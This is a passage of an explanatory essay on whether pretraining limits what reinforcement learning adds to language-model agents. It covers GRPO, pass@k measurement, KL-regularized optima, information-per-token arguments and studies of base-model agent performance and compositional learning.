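# Agentic tool use and long-horizon skills as evidence on whether pretraining caps what reinforcement learning can add

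## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the claim of a ceiling

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The first and by far the largest stage of training is pretraining, which fits the network to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Unlike the other stages, reinforcement learning (RL), usually the last major one, trains the model on its own attempts at tasks, making successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

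Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning (RL) contributes. Some think it only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, so pretraining sets a ceiling on what the finished model can do. Others point to agents, which are models that run in a loop with a terminal, a browser or a desktop, where they act, get a result and act again, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Models fresh from pretraining are mostly bad at this, while RL-trained models are good at it, which at least looks like a skill that RL added. According to Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, the answer affects where to invest. If RL expands what agents can do, the investment should go to better RL algorithms and exploration, but if RL only makes agents more reliable, it should go to pretraining and data quality.

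### How developers make a current model

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes pretraining on 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning prioritized early. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a bug report, a base model may well write a second bug report rather than fix the bug.

Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for "any intermediate phase" between training stages, typically longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on different data. GLM-5 was mid-trained on one trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then on 500 billion at up to 128,000 and 50 billion at up to 200,000. The data included about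 10 million software issues, each paired with the code change that addressed it, and the later steps gave extra weight to long documents and synthetic agent trajectories (full records of an agent's actions and their results).

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, explains that pretraining typically uses sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to save compute, and that its corpora contain almost no agent interactions. A whole code repository, or the history of its changes, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, too long to fit in one such sequence. The recipe's mid-training blend is about 41% issues and code changes, 20% whole repositories, 10% agent trajectories and 20% replayed pretraining data. The rest is commit histories, build logs and other long documents.

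The GLM-5 developers, like some others, call the product of both stages their base model. A checkpoint labelled "base" may therefore already have been trained on many agent trajectories, so any agent skill a study finds in it did not necessarily come from pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate demonstrations. GLM-5's demonstrations cover conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work. The developers leave mistakes in the demonstrations but exclude them from the training signal, so the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them.

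RL comes last in training, and GLM-5 had three rounds of it: one on mathematics, science and code, one on agent tasks in more than 10,000 environments across software engineering, terminal work and search, and one on general conversational quality. A final pass used earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover skills that the successive rounds had eroded. The argument about a ceiling mostly concerns RL with automatically checked rewards, in which a program runs the unit tests or compares the final number with the known answer. An older approach trains a second model to predict human preferences and uses its scores as the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Mellum 2, a coding model, avoided a learned reward model because every task in their RL data could be checked unambiguously, and the noise of such a model could have dominated the training signal.

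GLM-5 and Mellum 2 both use variants of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, 32 in GLM-5's reasoning round, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *r_i*, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm scores each attempt against its group: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r). Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones, in proportion to these scores, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. In the basic method, every token in an attempt shares that attempt's score, so a pointless command in a successful run gets credit too. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean,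 so every score is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

The ceiling argument is strongest when every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, calls RL "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. Even if a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time, and a group of 32 about 3% of the time. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the limits of the base model remain "largely unbreached" because the model learns only from its own attempts, the space of possible actions is vast and rewards are sparse.

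This arithmetic limits a single training step, but whether it limits a whole run is an empirical question. A group of failures yields no update from the current version of the model, yet the model changes as training goes on. Success on easier tasks shifts its habits on harder ones, and an attempt that the starting model would practically never have made could be common a thousand updates later. *What Broke & Why* itself credits RL with "judgment" (when to search again, which path to commit to, when to stop) and says none of the earlier stages can teach it, which seems inconsistent with the view that RL only sculpts what pretraining provides.

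### The agent loop, and how base models fail in it

Most of the early evidence for a ceiling comes from single-turn tasks, in which a model answers a mathematics problem and a program marks the solution. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes this kind of RL as a decision process with exactly one step. Agentic tasks involve many steps. At each turn, the agent chooses an action based on the task and the record so far, and the environment returns an observation. This continues until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns. The agent observes only part of the environment's state, and its actions change what it observes next.

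Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test in a calendar program. It runs the test suite and sees that a function returned 28 days for February 2000 where the test expected 29. It searches the code for the function, opens the file and finds a rule that century years are never leap years. It deletes the rule and runs the tests again. February 2000 now passes, but February 1900 fails. The agent reads the new error, restores the rule with an exception for years divisible by 400, reruns the tests and submits the fix when they pass. The individual steps are easy, but the agent needs skill to keep track of the task across them and, above all, to use the second failure to correct its first fix.

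*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models labelled "base" on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests to check each fix. Left to themselves, base models tend to write turns that the surrounding program cannot parse, submit before they have edited anything, or repeat the same command. They also tend to give up after a failed test. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, made a valid further edit after a failed test 32% of the time, against 64% for the finished version. For MiMo-V2.5, from Xiaomi, the figures were 28% and 57%, and about a third of the base version's runs ended with no code change, against fewer than 2% for the finished version. Overall success rose from 34% in the base version to 49% in the finished version for Qwen, and from 38% to 74% for MiMo. The base and finished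 versions ran under different scaffolds (the program around a model that supplies its tools and prompts), so these gaps reflect differences in both training and setup.

Still, 34% is high for a model that supposedly cannot act as an agent. A year earlier, *APTBench* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had called it "not feasible" to test base models end to end on tasks of this kind. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reported in the same month as the new results that base models typically have a success rate of zero on agentic coding, even over a very large number of attempts, because they cannot reliably produce a well-formed tool call.

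Most of the conflict probably comes from the interface. Qin and colleagues wrote the interaction as a log in Markdown with XML tags, a style common in pretraining text. They supplied the first three steps from an instruction-tuned model's run and allowed one short hint for each kind of breakdown. On a sample of 100 tasks, the same Qwen base model solved 33% in that format and 4% when everything had to be in JSON, a stricter data format. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by replaying a stronger model's successful run up to just before the edit that made the tests pass and having the base model continue from there.

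Both workarounds give the model help that can affect the result. Three borrowed steps can show it how the repository is laid out, even though Qin and colleagues checked that they did not give away the fix. A run replayed almost to success already contains most of the long-horizon work. But a score of zero under a standard scaffold is weak evidence that a base model cannot fix the bug, because a change of punctuation can move the result from 4% to 33%.

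### Counting attempts: pass@k

Average accuracy cannot distinguish a model that never solves a task from one that rarely does. The usual metric for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. Pass@k became central to this debate when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that base models overtook their RL-trained versions at large *k*.

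Running exactly *k* attempts and noting whether one passed gives a noisy estimate. The better procedure is to run a larger number *n*, count the successes *c*, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of *k* attempts that contain no success. With n = 64, c = 2 and k = 8, it reduces to (56 × 55) / (64 × 63), or about 0.76, so pass@8 is about 0.24. The same model's pass@1 is 2/64, about 3%. (Plugging that 3% into 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives 0.22. That shortcut comes out too low on average, which is the reason for the more elaborate formula.) For a benchmark, one averages the result over all tasks.

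An agent's pass@k also depends on how many turns each attempt allows. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot look up a film's director and then the director's nationality, however many times it tries. Zhai and colleagues therefore fix both *k* and an interaction budget *T*, the maximum number of turns in one attempt. A pass@k figure for an agent means little without its *T*, and given the JSON result, readers would also want to know the format.

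### Three things a "ceiling" could mean

The literal claim is that RL cannot produce any solution that the base model could never sample. This is true only because no such solutions exist. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's final operation, the softmax, gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large *k*, even random tokens would produce a correct answer. The literal claim would also hold for an untrained network, so it cannot be what anyone in the dispute cares about.

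Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it solves with nonzero probability as the number of attempts, *k*, goes to infinity, and "capability expansion" as RL adding a problem to that set. Under a strict reading, RL could never expand capability, because the base model already has some chance of producing any answer short enough to write down. (Some evaluations exclude the least likely tokens, which does reduce some probabilities to zero, but this results from the sampling settings rather than from training.) In practice, Zhai and colleagues measure success within 64 attempts of at most five search rounds each, which is different from their definition and much more useful.

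Their measurement is consistent with a ceiling set by a sampling budget, meaning that RL cannot reach solutions the base model would not sample in a realistic number of attempts. Wu and colleagues make this precise by calling a question accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some threshold. The height of the ceiling then depends on the threshold chosen. Yue and colleagues treat 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic, and Wu and colleagues go up to 16,384 on some puzzles. A task that a base model solves once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of being solved in 64 attempts, about 10% in 1,024 and about 81% in 16,384. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 0.3%, so repeated failure is weak evidence that a solution is out of reach. The problem is worse for agents because one attempt can take dozens of model calls and tool runs,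 which limits how many attempts are practical. Qin and colleagues made eight attempts per task.

Whether a gain counts as elicitation or teaching also depends on the sampling budget. Elicitation means making an ability the model already has appear more reliably, which Zhai and colleagues call efficiency improvement. Teaching means giving the model an ability it lacked. Suppose RL raises the success rate on that one-in-10,000 task to one in two. Someone who sampled the base model 16,384 times will probably call this elicitation, while someone who stopped at 64 will almost certainly call it teaching, even though they agree about the model. Elicitation and teaching are therefore two ends of a scale. The move from JSON to Markdown is at the elicitation end because it didn't change the weights. It suggests that a fair comparison should first give the base model its best format and credit RL only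 with the remaining gain.

The ceiling could also come from what earlier stages fix, such as the model's knowledge, its ability to read a screen, or the length of text it can attend to at once. Wu and colleagues doubt that RL with checked rewards could unlock advanced reasoning in every model, and give GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as their example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same GRPO recipe produced strong reasoning gains on Qwen models but failed on Llama. It attributes the difference to mid-training, which had left the Qwen models with habits of self-correction for RL to reinforce.

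RL can still teach a model a great deal under a limit of this sort. A model might learn from RL to debug for 200 turns but fail once the record of its work no longer fits in the context window. The limit is also less fixed than "ceiling" implies. Developers can change the mid-training data and run RL again, and an agent with a search tool can look up facts it did not learn in pretraining.

The same result can therefore be strong evidence about one version of the claim and no evidence about another. Suppose an RL-trained agent repairs software that its base version failed to repair in 64 attempts. This has no bearing on the literal claim, which no finite experiment could refute. It is direct evidence against a ceiling at a budget of 64 attempts, though the base model might succeed with 1,024 attempts or a format that suits it better. It is almost no evidence about the claim of fixed resources,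 because both models share the same pretraining and context window. Testing that claim requires varying the earlier stages while holding the RL constant, as in the comparison of Qwen with Llama. The growth in time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that models complete half the time) is even harder to interpret, because developers usually change the pretraining, mid-training and RL together from one model generation to the next.

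## The case that pretraining sets the limit

The version of the ceiling with the most evidence is the one set by a sampling budget. It dates from April 2025, when Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. DeepSeekMath's developers had already noticed in 2024 that RL raised single-attempt accuracy but often did little for pass@k, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Yue and colleagues tested this far more widely and drew a much stronger conclusion. They argued that the reasoning of RL-trained models is already present in their base models, and that RL makes some of it more likely while losing some of the rest.

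### The crossing curves

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues used true base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that another group had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems, with a reward only for the right answer. They also included two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The programming comparison was less clean because RL straight from a base model tends to be unstable there. One pair instead started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and the other from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The researchers sampled 128 answers per problem on most mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on small, hard sets such as AIME 2024 (30 American competition problems).

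The RL-trained models scored higher on a single attempt, in one case by nearly 30%. But the base models improved faster with more attempts, caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved four problems that its RL-trained version missed in all 1,024 attempts, and the RL-trained version solved none that the base model missed. The programming results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain them because a guessed program almost never passes every unit test.

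They also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested checkpoints on 821 similar problems that they had kept out of training:

| GRPO steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Qwen2.5-7B base) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, while coverage barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, reliability rose about 3 points and coverage fell more than 4. The choice of algorithm made little difference. Across GRPO and five alternatives, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model, and all six did on the easier MATH500 benchmark. So the safer reading is that RL failed to expand what the model could solve. The shrinkage seems to depend on how long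 the model is trained.

Crossing curves only show that both models reach the same answers. To compare the reasoning itself, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) )

where *x* is the problem and *y_t* is token *t* of a solution with *T* tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model would have predicted every token with certainty. They took two AIME problems, drew 16 solutions to each from the base model and 16 from the RL-trained model, and had the base model score them all. The RL-trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the base model's range for its own, so they looked like text the base model tends to write anyway. In a check on ten problems, the RL-trained model's solutions became less surprising to the base model as training went on.

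This is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, partly because there were so few problems and partly because perplexity is an average. In a 1,000-token solution, one decisive step that the base model would take once in 10,000 tries raises the perplexity by less than 1%. In an agent's trajectory of several hundred thousand tokens, the increase would be too small to notice.

Distillation (SFT on a stronger model's solutions) gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on R1's reasoning, and its pass@k curve stayed clearly above its base model's. Oat-Zero was trained from the same base model with RL, and the base model overtook it as k increased. The distilled model is an important control because it shows that pass@k can detect a new ability when training adds one. A teacher supplies solutions that the student would not have sampled, whereas in ordinary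 RL the student learns only from its own.

Most of these models were small. The one closest to the frontier was Magistral-Medium, which Mistral trained from an earlier model using RL alone. With one attempt per problem, it solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than the model it started from, but this lead narrowed steadily as the number of attempts, *k*, grew.

### Longer training and stricter marking

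One reply was that the RL had been too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project started from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model rather than a base model and trained it for much longer, on puzzles as well as mathematics, with measures to keep its answers varied. Its developers reported that RL had expanded what the model could solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then retested two of its models with thousands of attempts per question. The later model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Chance alone would change the result on some borderline questions, but it should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is probably real.

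The puzzles show why an overall count can mislead. On a hard graph-coloring task, RL raised the success rate on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, so RL almost entirely elicited an ability the starting model already had. On a puzzle about counting legs, the RL-trained model scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the RL-trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, however, the earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could do each operation these puzzles need but rarely combined them into a whole solution, and that RL rewarded the combination. This is only a hypothesis, but it is especially relevant to agents, whose tasks consist largely of combining steps.

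Wu and colleagues also repeated the comparison between RL and imitation, using SFT and RL to train the same base model on the same mathematics problems. On Minerva, the RL model scored higher with one attempt (41% to 36%), but the SFT model scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%). The base model without either kind of training scored 63% with 256 attempts.

A second reply is that pass@k can give credit for bad reasoning, because mathematics benchmarks usually mark only the final answer and a model with 1,024 tries can reach it through faulty steps. Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B,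 under ordinary pass@k, as before, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

This is probably the best single-turn evidence against the ceiling, though it covers only one pair of models and depends on a judge that its users call fallible. The gap was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and Minerva showed no improvement. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model got right, 24 of 25 had at least one sound chain of thought, as did five of six on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. Those samples are tiny, but they suggest that luck doesn't explain most of the base model's late successes.

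Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let *a* be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, *b* the chance that flawed reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO score of an attempt with sound reasoning approaches (1 − p)(a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever *a* exceeds *b*, so rewarding right answers also favors sound reasoning. The theorem is compatible with a ceiling set by pretraining, because it assumes a group with both successes and failures and describes sound reasoning becoming more common where it already occurs. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee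 Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make a model's reasoning checkable, or to make its answers depend on that reasoning.

### Reweighting what the model already does

The pass@k results have a theoretical counterpart. Many RL recipes subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The training then maximizes

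E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *r(y)* is the reward for output *y*, the KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. They read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They had RL from human preferences in mind, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for checked rewards.

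The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an output that starts at zero stays at zero. Two correct solutions also keep their relative odds. If the reference model is 1,000 times likelier to write a brute-force solution than an elegant one, the optimal policy is too. For a task with reward 1 or 0, a success rate of *p* becomes p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p). If the reference model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy solves it 1.5% of the time with β = 0.2 and 69% of the time with β = 0.1.

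Those numbers also show a weakness in the argument. The formula strictly supports only the literal claim that RL cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, and no output starts at exactly zero. How far RL can lift a rare solution depends on β, the weight on the penalty, and developers often make β very small. Yue and colleagues tried 0.001 in one run, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 10^434, and left the penalty out of their main controlled runs. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, however unlikely they were at the start. ProRL kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference with a more recent model, so the penalty no longer tied training to the original model.

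The formula also doesn't predict any loss of coverage. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that the exact optimum raises the success rate on every problem where it is above zero, so the shrinkage has to come from training on small samples. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success and give no direct signal about that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before any group includes it.

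This sampling argument is the more practical support for a ceiling, because it applies with or without the penalty. Yue and colleagues make a related argument that the space of possible texts is too large for RL to find a reward by random trial, so it needs pretraining to suggest sensible attempts. But an attempt that strays far from those suggestions is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps pulling the model back toward what it already does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from, but argues that a curriculum can provide the missing structure and extend what the model can do.

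### How much a pass or a fail can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), comparing how much information a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. At the start of pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a task of an hour or two might generate a million tokens, and would then learn less than a millionth of a bit from each.

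A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. At a success rate of *p*, it carries −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits, which is 1 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.08 at 1%. A run of a million attempts could deliver at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about 20,000 words of plain text. GLM-5's 27 trillion pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, come to about 80 trillion bits. On these numbers, it is hard to see how a model could learn programming from RL rather than from pretraining.

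Work on very small updates supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that RL updates, often smaller than a kilobyte, can nearly match the performance of full fine-tuning. The technique works well only with RL and only on large models, roughly as one would expect if large models already contain the skill and RL selects it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the same technique can reduce the update to a single adjustable number. A kilobyte is too small to hold a debugging manual, but it could hold instructions for combining things the model already knows in new ways. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether to call that a new skill.

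Ord acknowledges several limits to the argument. The figures for both pretraining and RL are upper bounds, developers can reward partial success, and one bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment. Go is evidence against treating the argument as proof of a ceiling, because RL produced strongly superhuman players from games that each end in a win or a loss, about one bit. Ord concludes that RL can take a model very far on the tasks it trains on but brings fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. The calculation also leaves out what an agent reads while working on a task. An error message contains far more than one bit, although standard RL methods use it only as context for the next action and don't train the model to predict it.

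Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark data that RL training needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The low information per attempt does not by itself explain Ord's estimate, because a constant handicap, even a factor of a million, would shift RL's scaling curve without making it flatter. The handicap would have to grow during training, as it might if attempts keep getting longer.

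### From mathematics problems to agents

Most of this evidence concerns a model that answers once, but the argument can be extended to agents because the web contains an enormous record of programmers' work. It includes shell sessions pasted into forum questions, commits with explanatory messages, bug reports with the discussion that solved them, and tutorials that list each command with its expected output. A model trained on this record has seen, in pieces, most of what a coding agent does. For example, it has seen the error for a missing package thousands of times, usually followed by the command that installs the package. On this view, RL gives the model the habit of doing these things itself, in the format the scaffold expects, for a hundred turns without losing track of the task.

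*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to whole trajectories, so the optimal agent is the starting agent with its high-reward trajectories made more likely. If so, one could get much of the benefit of RL without changing the model. The method runs several copies of a frozen agent in parallel. At chosen steps, a small trained network estimates how well each copy will do, and the method tends to drop the weak ones and duplicate the strong ones. In SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.01 out of 1 on a single run, 0.31 with the best of 15 runs, and 0.35 with the full method. With 25 trajectories, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed a version of the same model that another group had trained with GRPO.

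The last comparison makes sampling look better than it is, because the environment's own reward picked the best of the 25 runs. The models were also instruction-tuned, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining alone. Still, the jump from 0.01 to 0.31 without further training shows how badly a single run can understate what an agent can do. The Qwen base model's improvement at fixing bugs when only the format changed shows the same thing.

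The weakest part of the extension is the data, because pretraining corpora contain almost no agent interactions, according to NVIDIA's recipe. Published work is also tidier than an agent's experience, since a commit records the fix that worked and usually omits the failed attempts. A defender can reply that mid-training now supplies agent trajectories and is still next-token prediction. The claim then becomes that all training before RL sets the limit, not just pretraining, which is weaker but perhaps more accurate.

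Yue and colleagues did not make this extension. They list multi-turn interaction with an environment among the ways RL might exceed the limit, because it could give a model experience that was not in its pretraining. Every agent trajectory includes material from outside the model, such as error messages.

### Predictions for agentic tasks

If the position holds for agents, a base model given a suitable format and the same tools and interaction budget as its RL-trained version should, with enough attempts, solve nearly everything that version solves. Multi-turn pass@k studies test this directly. Single counterexamples are easy to find but hard to interpret. For instance, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines coding and terminal tasks on which the starting model failed every time and the RL-trained model passed at least once. A defender of the position would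 ask how many attempts the starting model had, since it might have passed with more.

If pretraining sets the limit, imitating a stronger agent's trajectories should also let the student solve tasks it previously could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. RL on the same tasks should mostly make the student more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and the student should stop solving a few that it rarely solved before.

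If pretraining sets the limit, the gains from RL should depend on the data the model was trained on beforehand. People have long written about terminal work, so RL should improve it quickly. Few web pages record where someone moved the mouse and what the screen showed next, so RL on desktop control should stall until developers add such data before RL. Performance should also level off with more RL on a fixed base model, and a better base model should raise that level.

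The riskiest prediction of this view is about long tasks. If RL only makes agents more reliable, base models fail at long tasks because they make mistakes on steps they can usually do, and a lower error rate per step should account for the whole improvement. The base model should also sometimes make every kind of move found in the RL-trained agent's successful trajectories, such as abandoning a plan after fifty turns and starting on a better one.

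## The case that reinforcement learning in environments teaches new skills

The case that reinforcement learning teaches new skills starts with the pretraining data, the weakest part of the ceiling argument. People rarely write down every command that failed to fix a broken build, what each one printed and why they tried the next, yet an agent's work consists mostly of these steps. Some long forum threads do record them, as when a user tries a suggestion, reports a new error and gets another suggestion. The base models that Qin and colleagues tested also recovered from some failed tests, though they may have learned this in mid-training.

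More recordings of experts would only partly fix the problem, because an agent also has to cope with its own mistakes. Suppose an agent trained on flawless demonstrations makes a mistake on 1% of steps and cannot recover, because no demonstration covers what comes next. On a 100-step task, it will spend an average of 37 steps at or past its first mistake. An agent that recovered immediately would lose an average of only one. Developers can leave mistakes in the demonstrations, as GLM-5's did, but those are usually another agent's mistakes. A model that tends to edit the wrong copy of a file needs practice at noticing this, and its own attempts are the only dependable source of such situations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that practice on single steps transfers poorly to long problems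 because the model must continue from whatever its earlier steps produced, and single-step practice may never cover those states.

This argument supports training on the model's own attempts, which can be done without RL. In rejection fine-tuning, the model attempts each task many times, a program discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate its own successes. If RL's advantage came only from training on the model's own attempts, rejection fine-tuning should work about as well.

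### Fifty steps in a row

The second argument is about what "already present" means. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It then completes the task with probability 0.7^50, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 16,384 attempts, the most that Wu and colleagues tried, the chance of at least one success is about 0.03%. If any nonzero probability counts as "already present", the base model can already do the task, even though it would almost never succeed. If RL raises the chance per step to 0.99, the model completes the whole task about 60% of the time. On this view, "elicitation" is a misleading name for that change.

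The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that one bad step ruins the attempt. Real agents can often undo a bad step, which raises the odds of success, but some tasks depend on a step far less likely than 0.7, which lowers those odds. The argument also applies only to whole solutions. The model could already take each step most of the time, so someone who thinks pretraining caps what RL can add can accept the arithmetic and still say that RL only made the steps more reliable.

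A more serious objection is that RL could not start from such odds. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, and a million attempts at this task would have only about a 2% chance of including one success. Pass/fail RL on this task alone therefore did not teach it to the model, and the training must also have included easier tasks, demonstrations or partial credit.

A curriculum supplies the easier tasks and can keep the success rate at about one in six or higher at the start of each stage. The same model completes a 5-step task 17% of the time, so about three quarters of groups of eight attempts contain a success for RL to reinforce. If this training raises the chance of success per step to 0.9, the model will complete 15-step tasks 21% of the time. If training on those raises it to 0.97, the model will complete the 50-step task 22% of the time.

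Partial credit and demonstrations can serve the same purpose. Partial credit rewards intermediate results, such as each test that passes. With a demonstration, developers can replay the first 45 steps of a successful run, let the model practice the last five, and then move the starting point back. But a demonstration supplies someone else's solution, which makes it harder to attribute the new skill to RL. Training on easier tasks first gives better evidence, because an easier task doesn't supply a solution to the harder one. Such a curriculum works only if what the model learns on short tasks carries over to longer ones, and researchers have tested this in small, artificial settings.

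### Teaching a model to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. They gave 25 string-transforming functions (one removes the vowels, another rotates the string) meaningless names such as func_16. They taught all 25 to an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The model first worked through examples with the definitions in view, and then trained on its correct answers with the definitions removed. They then used RL to train the model on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), with a reward only for the correct final string and no KL penalty. The test problems used only the functions left out of the RL pairs.

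After RL on pairs of functions, the model solved 64% of new pairs and 27% of triples, which it had never practiced. After RL on single functions, it solved less than 25% of pairs and almost nothing deeper. Rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs, which trained the model on its own successes, was not enough to match RL, reaching only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples.

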